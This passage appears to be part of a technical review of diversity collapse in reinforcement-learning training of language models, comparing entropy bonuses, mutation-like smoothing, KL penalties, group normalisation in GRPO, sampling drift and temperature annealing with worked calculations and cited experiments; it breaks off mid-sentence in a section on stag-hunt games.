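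*JURY-RL* (2026) describes the same mechanism under majority voting. As consensus grows, the advantages of samples that match the majority answer shrink towards zero, and the penalties for the rest grow without limit. If one sample in a group of eight disagrees, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38 each. If one sample in a group of 64 disagrees, its advantage is −7.94.

The KL penalty in GRPO's loss is such an undivided term. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analysed where training settles with this penalty and found that, for large groups, its weight is in effect multiplied by the standard deviation. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference policy gives the right one a probability of 10%. With the penalty weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, their formula gives the right answer a final probability of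 99.87%. Without the division, that probability would be 96.4%, and the wrong answer would be almost 30 times as likely.

Vojnovic and Yun also found that the penalty isn't quite what its name suggests. GRPO estimates the divergence of the policy from the reference, but at a resting point the gradient of that estimate equals the gradient of the reverse divergence, that of the reference from the policy. Hwang and Hwang work out the effect for a single choice among whole answers. The penalty pulls each answer's logit in proportion to the reference probability minus the current one. Under natural policy gradient, it would add

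λ (reference_i − p_i)

to the replicator equation, where λ is the penalty's weight. This is mutation at a fixed rate, with the reference policy deciding what the mutants become. By this measure, GRPO's KL penalty is closer to literal mutation than an entropy bonus is. Real language models apply the penalty word fragment by word fragment, so the match is only a guide. It is also very weak in practice. *TTRL* used a weight of 0.001, more than 300 times below the smallest lower boundary that Hwang and Hwang calculated for smoothing under the majority reward.

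Moving a term inside the division also has drawbacks. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that if an engineer subtracts the KL penalty from a right-or-wrong reward before the division, the penalty's weight varies as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right answer. The factor is 2 for a question that the model gets right half the time and about 10 for one that it gets right 99% of the time. The reward is scaled by the same factor, so the balance between reward and penalty on a single question doesn't change. But when a network learns many questions at once, the penalty has a much stronger effect on some than on others. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) adds that when all the main rewards in a group are equal, the division approximately cancels the coefficient of any secondary reward, so a small bonus has almost the same effect as a large one.

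### One bonus on either side of the division

Hwang and Hwang give each sample a bonus of −ln(share of the group that gave the same answer), so rarer answers get larger bonuses. Suppose a policy has nearly collapsed, and seven samples in a group of eight agree while one differs. The seven get a bonus of 0.13 each, and the differing sample gets 2.08. The policy can recover only if the differing sample has a positive advantage.

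If the code adds the bonus before the division, each of the seven gets a total of 1 + 0.13c and the dissenter gets 2.08c. The dissenter's total is higher if c is above 1/ln 7, or 0.514. The division then rescales the advantages but can't change their signs, so the threshold remains 0.514.

If the code adds the bonus afterwards, the division has already turned the dissenter's reward advantage into −2.65. The bonus contributes 1.70c, so c must exceed 1.554. A policy that is still varied needs only 1.375, by Hwang and Hwang's sums over all possible groups. Between 1.375 and 1.554, a varied policy stays varied and a collapsed one stays collapsed. The division has split one threshold into two, and the distance between them grows with the group size:

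| Group size | Before the division | After it, varied policy | After it, collapsed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

The calculations assume one leading answer, with the other samples all different from one another.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives independent evidence that the division moves resting points. With a different diversity bonus, the division shifted the calculated resting point by up to 0.19. Trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model, came within 0.01 of the calculated values for groups of four and eight.

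### The test on mathematics problems

Hwang and Hwang then tried the bonus in ordinary label-free training, where the model writes out full solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and chose them so that the model's majority answer was wrong on about half. Training ran for 200 steps without a KL penalty, and each step used 16 problems with eight solutions each. Every 20 steps, they drew 32 solutions per problem and counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of the answers were the same. They left out problems that had nearly collapsed before training and those where more than a tenth of the solutions had no final answer.

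They ran six seeds without a bonus, six with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division, and five with 0.6 after it. The theory predicts that 0.6 is enough before the division and far too little after it. In the table, pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single solution, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one right answer among 32 solutions. For the last row, a separate model that grades reasoning steps picked one of the 32.

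| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus before the division | Bonus after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems collapsed | 0% | 66–79% | 0–2% | 62–77% |
| pass@32 | 0.816 | 0.561 | 0.710 | 0.572 |
| pass@1 | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 | 0.487 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy of the grader's choice | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 | 0.528 |

The ranges for the two positions of the bonus don't overlap, which is strong evidence that position matters for this model. The evidence that the bonus is worth having is weaker, because it limited the damage from this training but didn't produce a better model than the untrained one. The bonus removed nearly all of the improvement in pass@1, and pass@32 still fell from its starting value. The grader did better with the bonus than without it in five of six seeds, but it did best on the untrained model.

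Tests of other coefficients, with three seeds each, put the thresholds near the predictions. With the bonus added before the division, all three runs collapsed at 0.45 and none of the six at 0.6 did. With it added after the division, two of three runs collapsed at 1.2 and the third was heading that way, while 1.8 prevented collapse in two runs. A bonus well above its threshold can do more harm than collapse does. In the third run at 1.8, and in one of three runs at 0.8 with the bonus added before the division, the model stopped giving final answers altogether and wrote until it reached the length limit.

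Hwang and Hwang list several limitations. They tested one family of models on a small set of problems, which were selected using the correct answers, and did not compare their method with any other method for preventing collapse. Label-free training did not improve majority accuracy on these problems, as it often does elsewhere. Their learning rate was also much higher than that of *TTRL*, though they trained only a small set of added weights. The leading answer's share settled at 56–67%, below the 71–88% that the theory predicts, so the theory was better at locating the threshold than at describing the policy above it.

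### Why even-handed noise can't correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang state a theorem that limits what even a perfectly placed bonus can do. Suppose the rule for updating one question's logits treats all answers alike, so that swapping the names of two answers only swaps their updates. Suppose also that the rule is smooth enough for the current logits to determine all past and future logits. Then the order of the answers' probabilities never changes.

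For answer B to overtake answer A, their probabilities would have to be equal at some moment. At that moment the two would differ only in name, so their probabilities would have to be equal at all earlier and later times. This contradicts A having been ahead earlier, so B can get closer to A but never reach it.

The theorem covers the agreement and majority rewards combined with even smoothing, an entropy bonus or the bonus for rare answers, with or without GRPO's division. If the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%, none of these terms will make the right answer more common than the wrong one, but they can keep it among the samples, where a grader may find it. The theorem doesn't cover a reward based on the right answers or a KL penalty with an uneven reference, because neither treats all answers alike. However, a reference that shares the model's mistakes would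 help little.

The theorem describes the average update, so luck in sampling can still change the order of the answers. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens under majority voting. When two answers start close together, a few lucky groups early in training can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In one simulated question with ten options and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the time. This resembles drift in a small population, and it is no more likely to favour a right answer than a wrong one in the same position.

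Questions in a real network also share parameters, so they don't learn separately as the theorem assumes. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes collapse to these shared parameters, which can push all the questions towards the same answer. In a small language model, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Hwang and Hwang saw signs of this in their single-letter test, where most questions settled on the same letter and some collapsed questions later switched letters together.

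Reliably correcting a wrong majority requires information about the answers themselves. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with outside tools, for example by running code, and gives verified answers more weight in the vote, so a right answer can win even with fewer votes.

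## Can a lost behaviour come back?

Under the replicator equation with two actions and fixed payoffs, the better action always takes over if it starts with a nonzero probability. A learner that tries one action at a time can miss the better action, because it stops learning about an action when it stops trying it. The rival views of entropy and mutation differ on whether such an action returns, and how soon.

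### Getting stuck with the worse action

Under Cross's learning rule, the one that Börgers and Sarin linked to the replicator equation, a learner that earns a reward r from an action raises that action's probability from p to p + ηr(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. Suppose that two actions start at 0.5 each, the worse one pays 0.5, and η is 0.5. Every time the learner picks the worse action, the better action's probability shrinks by a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.375, then to 0.281, and so on. The chance of picking the worse action for ever is

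(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.281) × … = 9.1%.

The better action's reward doesn't affect the calculation, because this learner never observes it. The total chance of ending up with the worse action is higher than 9.1%, because a learner can also try the better action a few times and then stop choosing it.

The product stays above zero because, along an unbroken run of worse choices, the better action's chances shrink so fast that they have a finite sum, 2. If they shrank slowly enough to have an infinite sum, the learner would be certain to try the better action eventually. Smaller steps reduce the chance of never trying the better action but don't eliminate it. At η = 0.1, it is about 1 in 120,000.

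A fixed minimum rate of random choice ensures that the learner will eventually try the better action again. If it picks at random between two actions 1% of the time, its chance of picking the better one never falls below 0.5% per step. The probability of not trying that action for 1,000 steps is then under 0.7%, and the probability of never trying it again is zero.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), by Jincheng Mei and colleagues, proves that natural policy gradient has the same weakness when it learns from sampled actions. The algorithm adds ηr/p to the logit of the action it samples. Dividing by p makes the average update equal to the exact natural gradient, which would lead to the best action. But each choice raises the chosen action's logit by at least ηr, so repeating one action shrinks the probabilities of the others geometrically, much as under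 Cross's rule. With the same starting values, the learner never tries the better action in about 8% of runs. The theorem covers any number of actions, and any action with a positive reward, however small, has some chance of taking over completely.

Plain policy gradient does not divide by p. With two actions, each time the learner chooses the worse one, the gap between the logits widens by 2ηr times the better action's probability, so the steps shrink as that probability falls. After k worse choices in a row, the better action has a probability of about 1/(2ηrk). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the learner is certain to try the better action again. In 2024, Mei and another group of colleagues proved that plain softmax gradient reaches the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate.

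Even if the learner is certain to try the better action eventually, it can take a very long time to do so. The probability that it has not yet tried the action after k steps falls roughly in proportion to k^(−1/(2ηr)). With ηr = 0.25, taking ten times as many steps makes this probability 100 times smaller, but with ηr = 5, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

These algorithms have no baseline, so they reinforce any action with a positive reward. If they subtracted the policy's true average reward, the worse action would have a negative advantage and become less likely each time it was sampled. GRPO instead subtracts the average reward of the sampled group, so a group that contains only copies of the worse answer leaves the policy unchanged. This avoids reinforcing the worse answer but doesn't help the better one return.

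### From one in a million

Suppose now that two actions pay the same and that one of them has fallen to a probability of one in a million. An exact entropy gradient in plain softmax changes the logit of an action with probability p at the rate

−τp(ln p + H),

where H is the policy's entropy. Natural gradient removes the factor p, which makes the push on this action a million times stronger. With τ and μ both equal to 1, the rare action takes this long to reach 10%:

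| Starting probability | Even mutation | Entropy term, natural gradient | Entropy term, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 620 |
| 1 in a million | 0.22 | 1.8 | 39,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 | 2.5 | 19 billion |

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.01, one unit of time is 1,000 training steps. A behaviour whose probability has fallen to one in a million then takes about 220 steps to recover with mutation, 1,800 with the entropy term under natural gradient, and 39 million with the entropy term under plain gradient.

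The reply that an entropy term quickly restores any action with a probability above zero therefore holds for natural gradient but not for plain gradient. Rad and colleagues derive their GRPO equation from plain gradient, which multiplies both the reward and entropy terms by the action's probability p. When p is one in a million, the entropy bonus has the same effect as an extra reward of 13.8τ for that action, but because of the factor p, neither the bonus nor a real reward can change its probability quickly.

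The shape of the bonus also affects how quickly a rare action recovers. Hwang and Hwang's smoothing bonus, which reproduces uniform mutation under natural gradient, raises a rare action's logit at a nearly constant rate under plain gradient. At a coefficient of 1, it brings the action's probability back from one in a million to 10% in about 12 units of time, compared with 39,000 for the entropy bonus.

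All these times assume exact gradients, which require a sum over every action. A program can compute that sum for a short list of actions, but a language model could write too many texts, so the program has to estimate the gradient from sampled outputs. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write the entropy gradient as an average over the policy's own outputs, so an output that the policy doesn't draw contributes nothing to the estimate. The average push still favours rare outputs, though it arrives very unevenly, so their argument that this preserves the feedback behind collapse seems too strong.

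The main obstacle to recovering a very rare answer is getting it sampled at all, and an entropy bonus does little to help with that. In groups of 16, an answer with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 62,500 groups. Over 10,000 groups for the same question, the chance of it appearing at least once is 15%. When it does appear, an entropy bonus with τ = 0.01 adds only about 0.14 to its advantage. If it is the only right answer in the group, its advantage from GRPO's reward is already 3.87.

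A language model produces a probability for every possible next word fragment at each point in a text, so the training code can compute the entropy there exactly, without sampling. An entropy bonus computed this way raises the logits of fragments that the model did not draw, though only slowly, at the speed of the plain gradient. It doesn't reach the later fragments of a text that the model never begins.

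### Genetic drift in training

Sampling can also eliminate behaviours that are just as good as the ones that survive. The Wright–Fisher model from population genetics describes this process. Each of the N individuals in a new generation copies a randomly drawn parent, so a type with share x has an expected share of x in the next generation, with variance x(1 − x)/N.

In *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009), Galla found a similar effect in two players who each observe N of the other's moves before updating their strategies. N acts like a population size, and the noise shrinks as 1/√N. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), he let the players choose among always cooperating, always defecting and copying the other's last move. With perfect memory, learning led to constant defection. With moderate memory loss, all three strategies could stay in use,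 much as they do under mutation, and small samples produced lasting cycles between cooperation and defection.

Galla also notes in his earlier paper that, unlike in biology, "in the learning system there is no extinction". His players score every strategy after each batch, including those they did not use, so fading memory can bring a neglected strategy back. A language model that learns only from its own answers is also subject to sampling noise but lacks this protection.

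Each GRPO group acts as a generation. If two right answers are equally likely, a group of 16 right answers splits evenly between them only 20% of the time. Rad and colleagues derive noise of the Wright–Fisher form from such imbalances, and so does *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026). In the second paper's update rule, the random part of each step is the learning rate η times the difference between an answer's share of the batch and its probability under the policy. When neither answer has an advantage, the chance that two answers drawn from the policy differ is therefore multiplied on average by 1 − η²/B per step, where B is the batch size. With η = 0.1, this chance halves in about 1,100 steps for batches of 16 and about 4,400 for batches of 64.

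This model has noise at every step, whereas GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward makes no update when every answer in a group is right. The policy can therefore drift among right answers only when some answers in the same group are wrong, and the drift slows as the policy improves. At 99% accuracy, 85% of groups of 16 answers produce no update.

### The diversity decay theorem

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's diversity decay theorem compares three training methods. STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions, and DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. For two right answers a and b, the theorem tracks the logarithm of p_a/p_b when there is no entropy term:

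| Method | Rate of change of ln(p_a/p_b) | Outcome without noise |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | (p_a − p_b) / total probability of right answers | The leading answer takes over |
| GRPO | 0 | The ratio stays the same |
| DPO | Opposite in sign to ln(p_a/p_b) | The two answers become equally likely |

GRPO therefore neither favours nor protects any particular right answer in this model, and noise can remove them one by one. The theorem also shows that a very small entropy term doesn't prevent these outcomes.

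For GRPO, the effect of adding an entropy term depends on how long training lasts. A term of weight ε adds −ε ln(p_a/p_b) to the rate of change of ln(p_a/p_b), where p_a and p_b are the probabilities of two right answers. Without noise, any ε above zero therefore eventually makes the right answers equally likely. With the paper's simulation values, ε = 0.0003 and a step size of 0.15, the logarithm shrinks by a factor of e in about 22,000 steps, but the simulations ran for only 5,000. The simulations had 12 possible answers, including eight right ones grouped into three strategies. GRPO settled on one strategy after a median of about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, but did not within 5,000 steps with batches of 64.

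The paper also proves that the noisy process has a unique stationary distribution, a classic benefit of mutation, but the proof depends on a reflecting floor, a minimum probability from which every answer bounces back. An entropy term cannot replace the floor in this diffusion model. When an answer's share x is near zero, the entropy term's inflow shrinks in proportion to x ln(1/x), while the noise shrinks only as √x. Feller's test shows that the share can then reach zero in finite time and stay there. With a constant inflow of μ/n, as under mutation, a share that reaches zero leaves it again. A real softmax policy never gives an answer exactly zero probability, but an answer that no group will ever draw is effectively lost too.

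### Drift or rich-get-richer?

Rad and colleagues disagree that GRPO is neutral among right answers. In their equation, the right answer with the highest initial probability takes over even without noise. The results differ because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the natural gradient, under which all right answers grow at the same relative rate. Rad and colleagues use the plain gradient, under which the expected rise in a right answer's logit is proportional to that answer's probability, so the logit of an answer at 40% rises twice as much as that of one at 20%.

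Lochab and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to decide between the two accounts. Their policy had 20 outputs with one logit each, and three of the outputs were right. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each:

| Starting ratio of the right outputs | Winner in the five runs |
|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial leader, every time |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial leader, every time |
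| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output three times, the others once each |

Under pure drift, an output's chance of taking over equals its initial share, so the leader would have won all five runs about 6% of the time from the first starting point and 1% of the time from the second. The results fit the rich-get-richer account much better, with drift determining the winner only when the outputs started with equal shares. Collapse was incomplete after 300 steps, when the entropy among the correct outputs was about 16% of its maximum in the first case and 32% in the second.

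Lochab and colleagues' formula gives a rare answer a small chance of recovery, although they describe the loss as irreversible once the answer's probability is far below one divided by the group size. In a group of K samples, an answer with probability p appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 7.7% for p = 1% and K = 8. An answer can also gain probability while it goes unsampled, although they state that it can only lose it. If a common wrong answer loses probability because a rare right one appeared in the same group, the unsampled answers gain some of what it loses. The experiment began with all three right outputs present, so it measured their loss but did not test whether a lost one could return.

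### Actions too rare to see succeed

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a useful action can be before training fails to find it. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games, so they knew exactly how often each action had appeared. In these games, a key opens a normal locked chest four times out of five. One chest in 20 has a changed lock, which only another tool, such as a hammer, can open. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice.

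The researchers varied how often players in the games switched to the hammer at that point. They then trained each model with a simple form of GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each. When players had switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4, and nine of ten with groups of 16. When players had switched in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs learned to. Training even cut the hammer's remaining probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

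Most runs learned the switch for either all nine tested rules or none. Before training, the researchers computed the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, and this number predicted which runs would succeed. With 10 such groups expected, about one run in ten learned the switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did.

The count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. With the most frequent switch and 102,400 attempts, only one of ten runs succeeded with groups of 256. Those attempts make up 400 groups, and only about 20 of them involve a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups could contain a success. Larger groups reduce drift, but for a fixed number of attempts they can also give the model fewer chances to learn from a rare action. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs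 from one to all ten.

A larger budget also brought back the action that had seemed out of reach. For a switch as rare as 1 in 232, the researchers gave 20 runs either four or eight times the original budget, and 15 learned it, compared with the 15.1 their formula predicted. By the same formula, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned. When the researchers continued training from failed runs, 21 of 30 learned the switch, compared with nine of ten that started from the original model. They could not distinguish this difference from chance.

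In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to switch after repeated failure, and this habit carried over because all the rules shared one network. A behaviour can therefore return without being sampled if training rewards a closely related one, an effect that has no counterpart in the simple equations.

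The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. Lower learning rates required two to three times as many successful groups, and a very strong KL penalty required about one and a half times as many. None of the experiments included an entropy bonus.

### Which remedies restore an absent behaviour

Here "absent" means so rare that the model is unlikely to draw the behaviour during training.

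| Remedy | Effect on an absent behaviour |
|---|---|
| Random choice at a fixed rate, or a leak | Restores it on a short list of actions |
| Exact smoothing term | Restores it on a short list of actions |
| Exact entropy term | Restores it quickly under natural gradient and extremely slowly under plain gradient |
| Exact KL penalty | Restores it only as far as the reference policy includes it |
| Entropy bonus or bonus for rare answers, estimated from samples | Slows its loss, but needs a lucky draw to bring it back |
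| Larger groups | Slow its loss through drift |
| Higher sampling temperature | Makes a draw more likely, after which the reward decides |
| More training on the same problems | Gives it more chances to appear and succeed |
| Solutions from outside the policy | Restore it without waiting for a draw |

UCPO, the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, shows how much depends on the estimate. It adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence of an even mix of the right answers from the policy's own mix of them. In theory, this penalty acts as mutation confined to right answers and would raise the logit of an absent right answer at a steady rate. In practice, the program gives larger weights to the rarer right answers in the group it has drawn, keeping their total advantage the same, and gives nothing to answers outside the group. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the share of problems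 with at least one right answer in 64 attempts was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher with UCPO than with GRPO for each of three models. This is good evidence that UCPO preserves variety, but not that it restores lost answers.

A KL penalty estimated from samples has the same difficulty in a more extreme form. Suppose an answer has a probability of 5% under the reference policy and one in a million under the current one. GRPO's estimate must multiply the answer's contribution by about 50,000 the rare times it appears to supply the right pull on average. Training code often limits the size of each update, which would remove most of that pull.

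Sampling temperature, by contrast, changes which answers appear. If a model choosing between two actions has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the rarer one at temperature 1, that chance rises to about one in a thousand at temperature 2. Training can then reinforce the rarer action if it earns more reward. However, the higher temperature applies to every word fragment of a long answer, so the text can become incoherent before it reaches the missing solution.

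Literal mutation works even less well on long texts. If a program picked word fragments at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce a particular 20-fragment solution once in 10^100 attempts on average. Giving every fragment a minimum probability keeps all texts possible, but it doesn't make a particular missing solution likely enough to appear. Solutions written by people or by another model avoid this problem because the policy doesn't have to find them.

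## Which optimum is reached when the noise is small?

A training method can keep every behaviour possible and still settle on the wrong one. Entropy terms and mutation both move the resting point away from the highest-reward policy. Reducing the noise reduces this bias, but how small the noise must be depends on its type and on the number of options. In games with several equilibria, the type of noise can determine which one is reached, even as the noise approaches zero.

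### One good action among many

With two actions that pay 1 and 0, an entropy term leaves the worse action a far smaller share than mutation spread equally over both actions does. At an entropy weight of τ = 0.1, the worse action keeps its softmax share, 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), or 0.0045%. At a mutation rate of μ = 0.1, it keeps 4.8%. At this share, y, selection removes the worse action at a rate of y(1 − y), which equals the rate at which mutation restores it, μ(1/2 − y).

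Now put a million bad actions beside the good one. Softmax gives the good action a weight of exp(1/τ) and each bad action a weight of 1. At τ = 0.1, that is 22,026 against a million, so the bad actions take 97.8% of the choices. Under mutation, the good action's share g settles where

g(1 − g) = μ(g − 1/n).

With n this large, 1/n is negligible and g = 1 − μ, so the bad actions take only 10%.

| τ or μ | One bad action, entropy | One bad action, mutation | A million bad actions, entropy | A million bad actions, mutation |
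|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.8% | 97.8% | 10% |
| 0.07 | 0.00006% | 3.4% | 38.5% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 5% |

An even spread over a million actions has an entropy of 13.8. At τ = 0.1, the bonus for spreading out is worth 1.38, which is more than the good action's payoff. The good action is chosen half the time when τ = 1/13.8, or 0.072. Mutation removes a fixed fraction of the good action's probability, however many other actions there are. Its threshold is μ = 1, the size of the payoff gap. At μ = 1.1, mutation removes the good action's probability faster than selection restores it, and that probability falls to about 1 in 90,000.

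A short argument limits the reward that an entropy bonus can cost:

1. The regularised optimum scores at least as high as any other policy on expected reward plus τ times entropy.
2. A policy that always takes the best action has zero entropy, so its score is the highest possible reward.
3. The entropy of the regularised optimum is at most ln n.
4. Its expected reward is therefore at most τ ln n below the highest possible reward.

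With two actions and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.069 and the true loss is 0.000045. With a million bad actions and the same τ, the bound is 1.38 and the true loss is 0.98.

Müller and Cayci (2024) prove a much sharper result in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Apart from slowly varying factors, the loss shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ measures the gap between the best action and the next best. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no analysis can improve on this rate.

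The payoff lost to mutation shrinks only in proportion to μ. Each bad action gains probability at a rate of about μ/n and loses it at a rate equal to its share times its payoff gap. These rates balance when its share is about μ/n divided by the gap. The loss from each bad action is its share times the gap, which is about μ/n whatever the size of the gap.

Müller and Cayci also connect the regularised optimum to selection without any noise. With fixed rewards, the replicator equation has the solution

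p_i(t) proportional to p_i(0) · exp(r_i t).

If the starting policy is even, this is softmax with τ = 1/t. They also prove that, for sequences of decisions, natural policy gradient without regularisation passes at time t through the exact optimum of an objective with a KL penalty of weight 1/t towards the starting policy. From an even start, pure selection therefore reaches the entropy-regularised optimum at τ = 0.1 after 10 units of time.

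This counts against treating entropy as mutation, because nothing has to replenish the worse actions in that policy. Selection just hasn't finished removing them. Mutation also produces a different mixture of actions. If three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a small μ leaves the middle action about twice as common as the worst, whereas softmax at τ = 0.1 leaves it 148 times as common.

### Sequences of decisions

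As with the two doors, an entropy bonus can draw an agent towards the branch with more options, and a small τ is sufficient if there are enough of them. Suppose the first branch leads to 100 continuations that each give a reward of 0.9, and the second leads to a single continuation with a reward of 1. With the entropy bonus, the first branch has a value of 0.9 + τ ln 100, or about 0.9 + 4.61τ, while the second still has a value of 1. The first branch therefore has the higher value when τ exceeds 0.1/4.61, or about 0.022.

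The agent's choices match a softmax over all 101 complete plans, so it takes the first branch with probability 100/(100 + exp(0.1/τ)). This probability is 0.5% at τ = 0.01, 40% at 0.02 and 93% at 0.05.

The entropy bonus accumulates over a long task, so with n options per decision, the bound on lost reward becomes τ ln n times the number of decisions. For 1,000 decisions with ten options each, even τ = 0.001 allows a loss of up to 2.3.

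If both branches give a reward of 1, the agent takes the first branch 100 times out of 101 at every temperature, so the preference remains as τ approaches zero even though the branches are equally good. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect. In problems with finitely many states and actions, vanishing temperature selects the optimal policy that stays closest to the reference on average over the states it visits. This policy can exclude an optimal action early on to keep later choices more even. In the paper's three-state test, the learned policy collapsed onto one of two equally good first actions.

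To fix this, they calculate the value of each action at a temperature σ much lower than the temperature τ used to choose between actions. With σ = τ², the odds in favour of the first branch become 100 to the power τ, so the agent takes that branch 61% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 51% at τ = 0.01. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that if σ/τ goes to zero, the limiting policy keeps every optimal action in proportion to its reference probability. Their proof doesn't establish how low the temperatures must be for a given accuracy.

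Random actions at a fixed rate change the best plan for another reason, as cliff walking, a standard teaching example, shows. An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, and a detour one row higher takes 15.

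If the agent moves in a random direction 10% of the time, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each of the ten squares beside it, and so a 22% chance of falling on each crossing. These falls reduce the average return by more than 22, far more than the edge route gains by being two steps shorter. On the detour one row higher, the agent falls only if it slips down twice before climbing back, which has a chance below 1% per crossing. By this estimate, the detour is better once more than about 0.8% of moves are random.

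An entropy bonus has almost the opposite effect. At τ = 0.2, the regularised optimum takes the shortest route about 97% of the time and practically never falls, because softmax makes a step with such a large penalty extremely unlikely. The bonus's bias appears at higher temperatures. Each extra step reduces the reward by 1 but can add an entropy bonus of up to τ ln 4, so above about τ = 0.75 an agent that doesn't discount the future does better by wandering around the grid than by reaching the goal.

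The route the agent learns also depends on how it values its future moves. If it assumes they will be noise-free, it learns the edge route and keeps falling off during training, but it learns the detour if it takes its own random moves into account. Both can end up on the edge route if the noise gradually fades to zero.

### Lowering the noise during training

Engineers often start with a high temperature and reduce it during training, a practice called annealing. Annealing removes the bias of the final policy without the moving reference policies used in zero-sum games, but it is difficult to choose how fast to lower the temperature.

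For a single decision, the average reward of the softmax policy rises with β = 1/τ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under that policy. The policy therefore changes mostly at values of β where this variance is large. With one good action and a million bad ones, the good action's share is 2.2% at β = 10 and 98.5% at β = 18. A schedule that lowers τ evenly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps crosses this range in only 44 steps.

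*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) bases a temperature schedule on this kind of reasoning. The schedule lowers the temperature slowly while rewards vary widely and faster once the agent's return settles. In a test with a simulated humanoid, it lowered the temperature without ever raising it. The usual automatic method first cut the temperature so fast that the policy became nearly deterministic, and later had to raise it again.

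According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the entropy term makes the optimal policy unique, and natural policy gradient with a suitable constant learning rate converges to it, reducing the error by a constant factor at each step. After k steps with learning rate η and temperature τ, the error is of order exp(−τηk). Lowering the temperature moves the regularised optimum closer to the true one but slows convergence.

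Müller and Cayci calculate the temperature τ that best balances the remaining training error, about exp(−τηk), against the bias, about exp(−Δ/τ). The two are equal when τ = √(Δ/(ηk)), which gives a total error of order exp(−√(Δηk)). With Δ = 1, η = 1 and k = 100 steps, the best temperature is 0.1 and the error is about 0.00005, ignoring constants. Earlier theory, which used only the bound proportional to τ, gave an error of about 0.05.

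But Müller and Cayci show that natural policy gradient without an entropy term has an error of order exp(−Δηk), which is far smaller still. When the gradients are exact, the entropy term slows the approach to the true optimum. Its benefits must come from elsewhere, for example protecting a learner that sees only sampled rewards and could otherwise get stuck on a worse action.

For plain softmax policy gradient, *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates a theorem that Mei and colleagues proved in 2020. With an entropy bonus and exact gradients, the error relative to the regularised optimum shrinks exponentially if the best action's probability stays above some positive constant throughout training.

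Learning from samples is harder. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) gives a bound on the number of samples for an agent that tunes its temperature to reach the unregularised optimum. The bound is exponential in 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look, where γ is the discount factor. Earlier work had proved that softmax gradient without entropy can need at least exponentially many steps, so adding entropy does not clearly remove the problem. The paper recommends replacing both softmax and the usual entropy with a matched pair based on Tsallis entropy, a different measure of spread, for which its bounds suggest faster learning.

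### Two players and two kinds of noise

With fixed rewards, both kinds of noise lead to an optimal policy as they vanish, but in a game with several equilibria, they can lead to different ones.

In a stag hunt, let A be the payoff a player loses by abandoning mutual cooperation, and B the payoff a player loses by abandoning mutual defection. If A = 1, B = 2 and a defector always gets 0, then mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and a lone cooperator gets −2. Defection is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better reply to a partner who chooses by tossing a coin.

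The switching rule of Foster and colleagues covers both kinds of noise. If a player mutates to each action with probability μ, it makes a switch that would lose it L with probability

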